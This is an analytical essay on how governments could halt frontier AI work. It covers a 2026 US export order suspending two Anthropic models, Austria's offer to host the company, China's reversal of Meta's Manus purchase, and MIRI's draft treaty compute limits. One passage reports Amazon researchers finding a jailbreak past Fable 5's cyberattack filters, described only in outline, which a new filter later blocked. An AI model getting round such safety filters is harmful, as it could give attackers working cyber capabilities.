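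It is hard to know which version is closer to the truth. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. This fits the first version, where each would stop if the others did. But a developer in the second version would also publicly support a joint stop, because it prefers 0 to minus 1, and would then gain by breaking the agreement. Their statements therefore do not show whether a promise from rivals would be enough or whether each company would need to face a penalty.

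Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, responded that she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. EU fines could serve as the penalty in the example only if the EU first made it an offence to continue training, and they would apply only to developers that sell in Europe. If a third developer with no European customers kept training, the shared risk of minus 4 would return, and A and B would also lose customers to it.

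## The June 2026 US order to Anthropic and Austria's invitation

The US government acted more quickly than the EU, which was still preparing its first formal case in December 2026. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. Later that month Austria proposed that the EU offer the company a home, which raised the question of whether an American developer could leave the country if it wanted to.

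### The order day by day

Anthropic released the two models, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted organisations doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's filters.

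Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes it at length. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date and gave no reason. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

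The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by cutting off Americans as well. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, so Anthropic took less than seven hours to comply. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before it acted, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the control.

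On that day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

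### A letter to one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security mostly controls exports through published lists, and adding an item normally takes a public rule. An "is informed" letter avoids that delay by notifying one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, effective at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, by a former State Department legal adviser, notes that the bureau has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth the adviser calls unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the Anthropic letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

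The order could apply inside the United States because American export law covers knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in Ohio explains a controlled design to a visiting German colleague, Germany may gain as much as if the engineer had mailed the drawings there. The regulations therefore treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States.

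It is much less clear that using a model releases any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because a customer receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The government might answer that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by distillation. But if the chance of laborious copying does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

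Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. A model's answer that helped someone build such a tool might count as technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular kind of answer. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

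The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order shut out Canadians and Britons too, and the letter identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the four House members asked whether the department had first held the consultation the statute requires. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

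Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case for the order persuasive, reasoning that an official who fears a leak of dangerous capability should stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later. This reasoning justifies acting quickly, but it does not explain why an order about foreign military intelligence had to cover everyone.

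### Two accounts of the danger

The Commerce Department did not publicly explain the order. Rozenshtein relates the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. He described the result as giving "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

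Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

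Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay calling for such a power, with protection against political favouritism. The company complained that the order did not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Neither account is neutral. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic was fighting in court. Sacks had accused the company of being "woke", and the defense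 secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Anthropic, for its part, was judging its own filters, and it had told the public in the spring that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn thought the government had simply believed the company's advertising.

The outcome of the dispute favours Anthropic's description of the flaw. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the department lifted the controls. A weapon-grade capability would probably have taken more than a new filter to contain. Officials could not have known on 12 June how easy the repair would be. They could have asked for it and waited a few days, but the two sides disagree about whether they did.

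### The terms on which it ended

Anthropic announced four commitments on 30 June. It would give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research, and it would work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick had written in a letter of 26 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

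An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release and ruled out any compulsory licence, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Ten days later the government showed it could remove a model whose developer had displeased it. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. That seems right, although a licensing system normally has published criteria. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covered. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

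### Why training could continue

A home state can therefore end public use of a frontier model within hours, without holding a court hearing or entering a building. That is far faster than any action in the nuclear cases. But Lutnick's letter covered exports and transfers, and a company exports nothing by training a model in the United States with staff who are citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic trained its new filter while the order was in force. By 9 August it had also released Claude Opus 5, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

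The order may have slowed research a little, because Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control on weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, speculated that people who want AI development to slow down might welcome the order, but a developer could keep training at full scale by reassigning some of its staff. To impose a halt, Washington would need power over training itself, which Congress has not clearly given to any agency.

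The speed of the recall also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where goods can be stopped at some physical point. The events of 12 June look like a counterexample only because Anthropic ran the models on servers under its control and chose to switch them off. Officials did not find out how long it would take to force an unwilling company to do the same.

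Anthropic had strong reasons to obey. It had confidentially filed to go public that month, a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and its managers and offices were within reach of American prosecutors. A developer that expected a halt to destroy its business might weigh the penalties differently. Such a developer might also have gone to court, where doubts about deemed exports would have given it a fair chance of delaying the order.

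### Austria's letter

The order angered governments whose citizens had lost access. Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026) reports that on 14 June the European Commission was assessing the effects and warned that such measures should not discriminate against international partners. DW reports that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter arguing that the curbs deprived cybersecurity defenders of their strongest tools.

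Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He said Europe could offer "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company", according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* of 28 June. The Decoder reported his complaint that an EU market of 450 million people had lost access overnight.

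The letter did not specify a method. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that Pröll might have meant a European subsidiary, an equity stake, a deal to keep data in Europe, or something looser. He named no site, sum of money or supply of chips. Capital would have been the hardest promise to keep, because investors valued Anthropic at more than one and a half times Austria's annual economic output.

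Pröll acknowledged that people would doubt that the plan was possible, but argued that its difficulty was not the real question. Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment, and Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June. The Commission had already chosen the easier course of talking to Washington about restoring access. The Next Web adds that Pröll's plan would raise legal, competition and security questions that no single member state could settle, and that inviting an American company fits poorly with the EU's preference for European developers such as Mistral. Unlike Pröll, The Decoder concluded that Europe needs its own AI infrastructure.

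The US government removed the immediate reason for the proposal two days after it became public. The underlying worry remained. On 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about the safety of the company's products and Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Pröll offered Europeans a more dependable supply of Anthropic's models and did not propose to relax any rule for the company. Mobutu had handed OTRAG power over part of a province, whereas a developer in Vienna would still have to obey the AI Act. The EU could also enforce the Act more easily against a company with staff and equipment on its territory. The invitation would help a developer escape an American halt only if the EU stayed out of the agreement.

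### Whether an American developer could leave

An American developer could probably move its people and model weights out of the country if it acted before the government did, but it could not stay at the frontier for long unless the government let it buy chips. A move to Austria, or any other friendly country, would require five things, and American law gives the government a different degree of control over each.

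Weights are the easiest to move and fairly easy to control legally. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. While the June letter was in force, Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by sending Fable 5's weights to Vienna without a licence. But the letter named only two models, so Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8's weights. No general rule covers weights, because the government cancelled the Biden-era rule without enforcing it. A developer that copied its weights to an Austrian server before receiving a letter would therefore probably break no export law.

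A new rule on weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech either way. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software and largely failed. Even under a valid ban on exporting weights, the government can only punish a company after the weights have left the country, and the punishment means little if the company has nothing left in the US to lose.

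Chips are the strongest obstacle to relocating. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, one of its main investors, so it would have to rent or build data centres in Europe. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, so the bureau could avoid most of the objections to the June order by sending Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to the relocated company. It would still need a national-security reason for refusing an ally. Many of the largest data centres in Europe belong to American companies, which Washington can pressure at home, and European operators depend on American-designed chips as much as those in Johor do.

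The United States does not currently limit such sales to Austria. The government also cancelled the Biden-era rule's planned caps on chip exports to many countries, including Austria. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, published in 2025 by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists a stricter worldwide licensing system among the possible replacements, so the government could bring limits back. New limits would not affect chips already in Europe, so a developer that had spent years building a European cluster before a halt would be much better placed than one that left in a hurry.

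Staff are the hardest to keep in the country. The United States has no general power to stop its citizens from emigrating and working for a foreign company. Export law applies to controlled technology that employees take with them, but hardly to their general skill at training models. The closest precedent is from October 2022, when the bureau began requiring Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip factories in China. Extending that requirement to commercial AI work in an allied country would take a new rule and perhaps a new statute. China has been less constrained, and pulled back Manus, an AI firm that had already left the country.

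Foreign employees could leave even more easily, and the June order gave them a reason to. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. A home state that uses nationality to control a developer may lose some of the people it most wants to keep. But employees with shares in a company about to go public have a financial reason to stay until they can sell.

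American investors may generally own shares in an Austrian company, but the US government could make the move expensive for them. If a company moves its legal seat abroad and its old shareholders keep at least 80 per cent of it, American tax law usually still treats it as American. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the president could try to extend those rules to a holdout elsewhere.

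Sanctions would be the harshest measure. Under the emergency powers law, the president can block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Treasury has used sanctions to cut Russia off from some cloud services. If the developer reincorporated in Vienna, it would become a foreign person exposed to sanctions, and colleagues left in San Francisco would be exporting whenever they sent it controlled technology. The law exempts "informational materials", and a developer would argue that its weights and its models' answers qualify. The threat alone might stop a company that needed outside money from moving, since few investors would put billions into a developer that Washington might sanction.

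A relocated developer would risk losing American customers. The government can stop its own agencies from buying, as it did with Anthropic in February, but it would have more trouble stopping private companies. The executive order on foreign information technology was written for imports from foreign adversaries, and Austria would be hard to classify as one. Sanctions could cover private buyers if the courts upheld them.

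The developer would mainly gain European customers, and American law could do little to stop them from buying its models once it was running them on chips it already had. But those customers might find another supplier if the developer took a year or two to rebuild in Europe. China's Z.AI released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, promising borderless access, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later, according to Lawfare.

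## Manus, an AI firm that left China and was pulled back

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as research or coding on their own. In 2025 it moved its staff from China to Singapore and sold itself to Meta for about $2 billion. China then ordered the sale undone, although both companies were formally foreign, and by August 2026 Meta had given Manus up. Like OTRAG, Manus had not defied any agreement, but it had left its home state as a holdout might.

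### From Wuhan to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, developed Manus at the Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the American law firm O'Melveny, traces the company to Wuhan and Beijing. Butterfly Effect released the agent in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, a reference to the Chinese developer known for strong, cheap models. The next month, the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million, according to the research firm Sacra.

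The US Treasury looked into whether Benchmark's investment in Manus complied with American restrictions on investing in Chinese companies. Senator John Cornyn accused Benchmark of subsidising "our biggest adversary in AI" (Fortune, 2025). That summer Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff there. The move got round the American investment limits, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). It also gave Manus access to American AI models and advanced chips, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*. American rules therefore helped push the company out of China.

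Manus's legal structure changed less in 2025 than it seemed, because its Singapore company appears to have existed for about two years before the staff arrived. An article published by the legal directory Chambers identifies the company as Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. and gives a registration number that begins with 2023. Singapore starts these numbers with the year of registration.

By December 2025 Manus's subscriptions were bringing in more than $100 million a year. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. The promise addressed Cornyn's complaint, but it also made clear to Beijing that an American rival was taking full control of a prominent Chinese AI company.

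### How China reached a sale abroad

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine Meta's acquisition of Manus. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the top planning agency, summoned Xiao and Ji to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules. Officials then told the two men, who lived in Singapore, that they could not leave China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

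On 27 April, an NDRC office issued a one-sentence order that prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and told the parties to revoke the deal, in the wording of Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The order gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

The office that issued the order runs China's security review of foreign investment, under measures in force since 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an account by a Beijing lawyer, explains how the review works. A foreign investor must notify the office before taking control of a Chinese business in a sensitive field, which includes information technology and other "key technologies". Control can mean owning more than half the shares, or having enough influence over the target's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The three stages of a review can take 105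 working days, or longer in special circumstances. If the office prohibits a deal, it can make the parties sell shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

O'Melveny adds that the office can review a deal that nobody reported to it, and that this was the first time it had ordered a completed deal undone. Officials had considered other laws. Rules on technology exports and data transfers do not let them reverse a change of ownership. Competition law might have let them do so, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning.

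The order's weak point was jurisdiction, which Beijing had not explained, as the research firm Trivium China (2026) observed the next day. The measures apply to investment within China, but Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026) suggests two arguments Beijing could use. The original Chinese parent might still have had some presence in the country, or the technology might have needed approval to leave, in which case China would never have lost its authority over it.

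Zhou favours something close to the second argument. He writes that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business, and that Manus's algorithms, engineers and early data came from China wherever its holding company was registered. The order's reference to a "project" instead of a named company fits this reading. But the decision came without reasons, so his account is a lawyer's reconstruction. His reading would also give China a claim with no obvious end, because a company that closes its last Chinese office still cannot change where its engineers wrote the first version of its software.

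### Why the parties obeyed

Trivium China was unsure what Beijing would do if Meta ignored the order. The measures allow officials to order a sale of assets, and Zhou mentions sanctions on a violator's credit record, but neither company was in China. Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Yet within a day Meta was reportedly preparing to comply with the order.

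Beijing's most direct leverage was over the founders. They had moved their company and their homes out of China, but they went back when the NDRC summoned them. From then on Meta could not freely employ the two people at the centre of what it had bought, whatever a court in Singapore or California might have thought of the order, because China can enforce an exit ban without a foreign government's help. Officials could also use relatives and property in China to put pressure on the employees who stayed in Singapore, although the reported restrictions covered only Xiao and Ji.

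Beijing could also put pressure on some of the sellers. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and two Chinese venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG, were early backers of Manus and could not easily defy the NDRC.

Meta had less to lose in China than most large American companies because the government already blocks its consumer apps. But Chinese companies that advertise on Facebook and Instagram to reach customers abroad accounted for roughly a tenth of its revenue in 2024. There is no public sign that Beijing threatened this income. Trivium China also raised the possibility that Beijing could use export controls, which carry criminal penalties. A criminal case would have been most dangerous for Xiao and Ji, who were already in the country.

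Meta has not explained why it complied, so it is unclear how much each of these pressures mattered. The exit ban probably mattered most, because it is the only one Beijing is known to have used.

Singapore's government seems to have played almost no part in the reversal. There are no reports that it helped China or tried to protect a company based on its territory. The founders had travelled to Beijing themselves, so Singapore did not have to decide whether to hand them over, and Meta complied, so Singapore's courts had nothing to enforce. China did not need to press Singapore, whereas foreign governments that wanted OTRAG out of Zaire had to press Mobutu. China would have found it much harder to deal with a founder who stayed in Singapore and ignored the summons.

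### Meta gives the company up

From the start of June 2026, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems. It also told employees to wind down their use of Manus, while the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Later that month, the early Chinese backers were planning to buy Manus back for the full $2 billion and considering a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, 2026, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*).

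Manus announced on 11 August that it would be independent again. To comply with what it called regulatory requirements, it deleted data that some users had generated since 29 December, the day it announced its sale to Meta. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026), citing a person close to Manus, reports that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG were among the investors who bought the company back for $2 billion. It also reports that Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta, did not take part, and that Tencent acquired Benchmark's old stake and became the largest shareholder. By early September the original founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

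In October Manus raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested, and the round may have changed the size of Tencent's stake. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (2026), gives the parent's name as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. Manus had promised to have no Chinese owners, but its backers were now mostly Chinese and its parent seemed to be Chinese too.

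Reversing the sale could have been much messier. The Information reported that Benchmark had already passed its proceeds on to its own investors, and a New York takeover lawyer doubted that Meta could recover its money from the sellers. The buyback solved this problem because new buyers repaid Meta and Benchmark could keep its profit. But it required Chinese investors with $2 billion to spend, and no group of investors could easily do the same for Anthropic, which was worth nearly 500 times as much by mid-2026.

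Ownership was also the only thing China could fully restore. Meta had owned Manus for five months before it cut the data links, and Meta's engineers kept whatever they had learned.

### An agent company without a frontier model

Manus does not train frontier models. Zhou describes part of its technology as "multi-model orchestration", software that divides a task among several models and combines their work. Ji said in 2025 that Manus used Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Manus therefore had no large training cluster to move and could leave China within a few months. A halt on training runs above a set scale would not have applied to it.

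Manus is a poor guide to how hard it would be to bring back a frontier developer. Much of Manus's value lay in its team, so restricting two people put the purchase in doubt. If a frontier developer's founders were stuck in their home country, colleagues abroad could keep using the weights and, with enough chips, continue training. China also wanted Manus to carry on its work under Chinese owners, so its founders could accept China's terms and still have a growing business. A home state enforcing a halt would have to make a company stop its work.

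The American order to Anthropic in June took effect within hours, but Anthropic had never left the United States. China issued its order nearly four months after the sale of Manus was announced, and carrying it out took almost as long. A developer with a trained model could do a lot in that time.

### New Chinese rules on leaving

China has since made this kind of departure harder. In April, Bloomberg reported that officials had told promising AI companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), the securities regulator was also tightening its treatment of "red chip" structures, in which an offshore company owns a mainland business and sells shares abroad.

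Travel restrictions on AI staff followed. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed government approval to travel abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the government does not seem to have published the restrictions.

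China announced its new rules on investment abroad on 1 June, and they took effect a month later. They extend official supervision over the whole life of an overseas investment and explicitly tie it to national security for the first time, according to Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*. They also restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes this restriction and argues that Western governments should keep researchers through better funding instead of copying such controls.

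On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal would cover deploying restricted models on servers abroad but not access through an app, website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under these rules, a Chinese developer could serve foreign customers from China but, unlike an American developer today, would generally need permission to move its model abroad.

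The proposal seems aimed more at letting officials decide whether models leave China than at keeping them there. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would do little about a model that a Chinese company trains on rented chips abroad, unless officials treat the training method as the export.

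### Starting abroad

Trivium China warned that a crackdown might lead founders to avoid starting companies in China at all. So far this is mostly a prediction. The Chinese entrepreneurs and advisers Lim and Loo interviewed in Singapore expected slower deals and more requests for approval, but not an end to expansion abroad. One of them, Ellen Cheng, who works with Chinese AI founders, said the founders were largely unfazed. She said they still saw Singapore as the best base for a global business and knew that Chinese law on staff and data would still apply to them there.

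Registering a company in Singapore from the first day would not be enough to escape that law, since Manus apparently had a Singapore company well before it moved. As Zhou reads the law, founders would also have to hire their engineers, write their software and collect their data outside China. Founders already living abroad could do this, but a team at a Chinese company would first need permission to travel.

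## Draft treaty terms for companies and researchers

The orders to Anthropic and Manus came from two different governments, each acting under its own law. A halt would need terms that apply in many countries at once. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt them.

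### The limits

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other states. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Every member would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling, and nobody could recall the ones with published weights. The draft therefore lets people keep using older models but caps any further training of them at 10^23 FLOP.

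The ceiling is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's extra duties begin, and a hundredth of Belfield's figure for frontier runs in 2024. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they wanted to leave room for better algorithms. A frontier developer could keep selling its existing models and might get exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, but it would have to stop making better general models.

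The second limit applies to equipment. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but operators of small clusters might have to move them into larger data centres. Each member would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would need the technical body's approval to move chips. Members would refuse almost all sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. This would depend on there being few suppliers, as American export controls already do.

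### How long a forbidden run would take

An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume a developer would train on 8-bit numbers at half the chip's top speed, or about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would take 62.5 million seconds, or about two years, to perform 10^24 operations. The table's last column gives the date, counted from the treaty's start, by which they want authorities to be monitoring clusters of each size.

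| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |

Under the timetable, authorities would have about as long to find a cluster as the cluster would need to finish a forbidden run. At 40 per cent of 10^15, a more typical rate for 16-bit training, every run would take two and a half times as long, giving authorities some extra time. The timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, including the small ones that, according to the commentary, would take two years.

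According to the commentary, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably easy, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is therefore the worrying case, because authorities may not find it and it can reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks. The 4,000 to 6,400 chips that Hsu's $160 million would have bought could do so in two or three days. One run of that size would probably not be dangerous, since the ceiling includes a margin for error. But in a year the 1,000-chip cluster could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the ceiling.

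A company might also split its chips into groups of 16. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, and it bans research into training methods that would work across many unmonitored sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already warned that sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly do a large training run. Its main safeguard was to track chips from the factory, since covert data centres may be hard to detect, but this does little about chips that left the factory before tracking began.

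### What a company would owe, and to whom

The draft places its duties on states. A member promises not to train above the ceiling and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. A company's obligations would come from national law, as they do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the American statutes that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty protecting the ozone layer to private industry.

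For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a company would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, supply copies of the model on request, and stop if the technical body ordered a pause. Either the American or the Chinese inspector could withhold approval, so a company in California would need a Chinese official to approve a medium-sized run in its own data centre.

A company would have almost no standing. Only members could raise a dispute, and the draft provides no appeal against a refused training run. A company could ask the technical body what research the treaty forbids, or to move the boundary. Other states could not get access to a company's models without its agreement, though the technical body could test them.

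Individual employees would have more protection than their employers. The draft would protect staff, contractors, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with family members at risk. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports, require members to offer asylum, and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. These protections still depend on governments honouring them. But a company planning a secret training run would need many people to keep quiet, and any of them could report it to an international body.

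The United States and China could also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. They could interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work now. A member could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. However, the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of an American developer, and China could do the same for DeepSeek. As a remedy, each country would use its own intelligence services to watch the other, including any company the other had shielded from inspection.

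### Researchers who move abroad

A member may not assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by providing tools or chips. In the commentary's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping the part on its own territory.

In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI says these duties travel "with people and organizations". That would make it unlawful for members' citizens and companies to enable banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved to a non-member state would still risk arrest. The articles do not go that far. The ban on assistance binds states, the penalties are for "domestic researchers", and no clause covers arrest or extradition. A national law like Germany's on weapons specialists could fill the gap,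 but only if host states handed people over. The commentary also suggests that members might treat deliberately building superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes, but neither the United States nor China has joined it.

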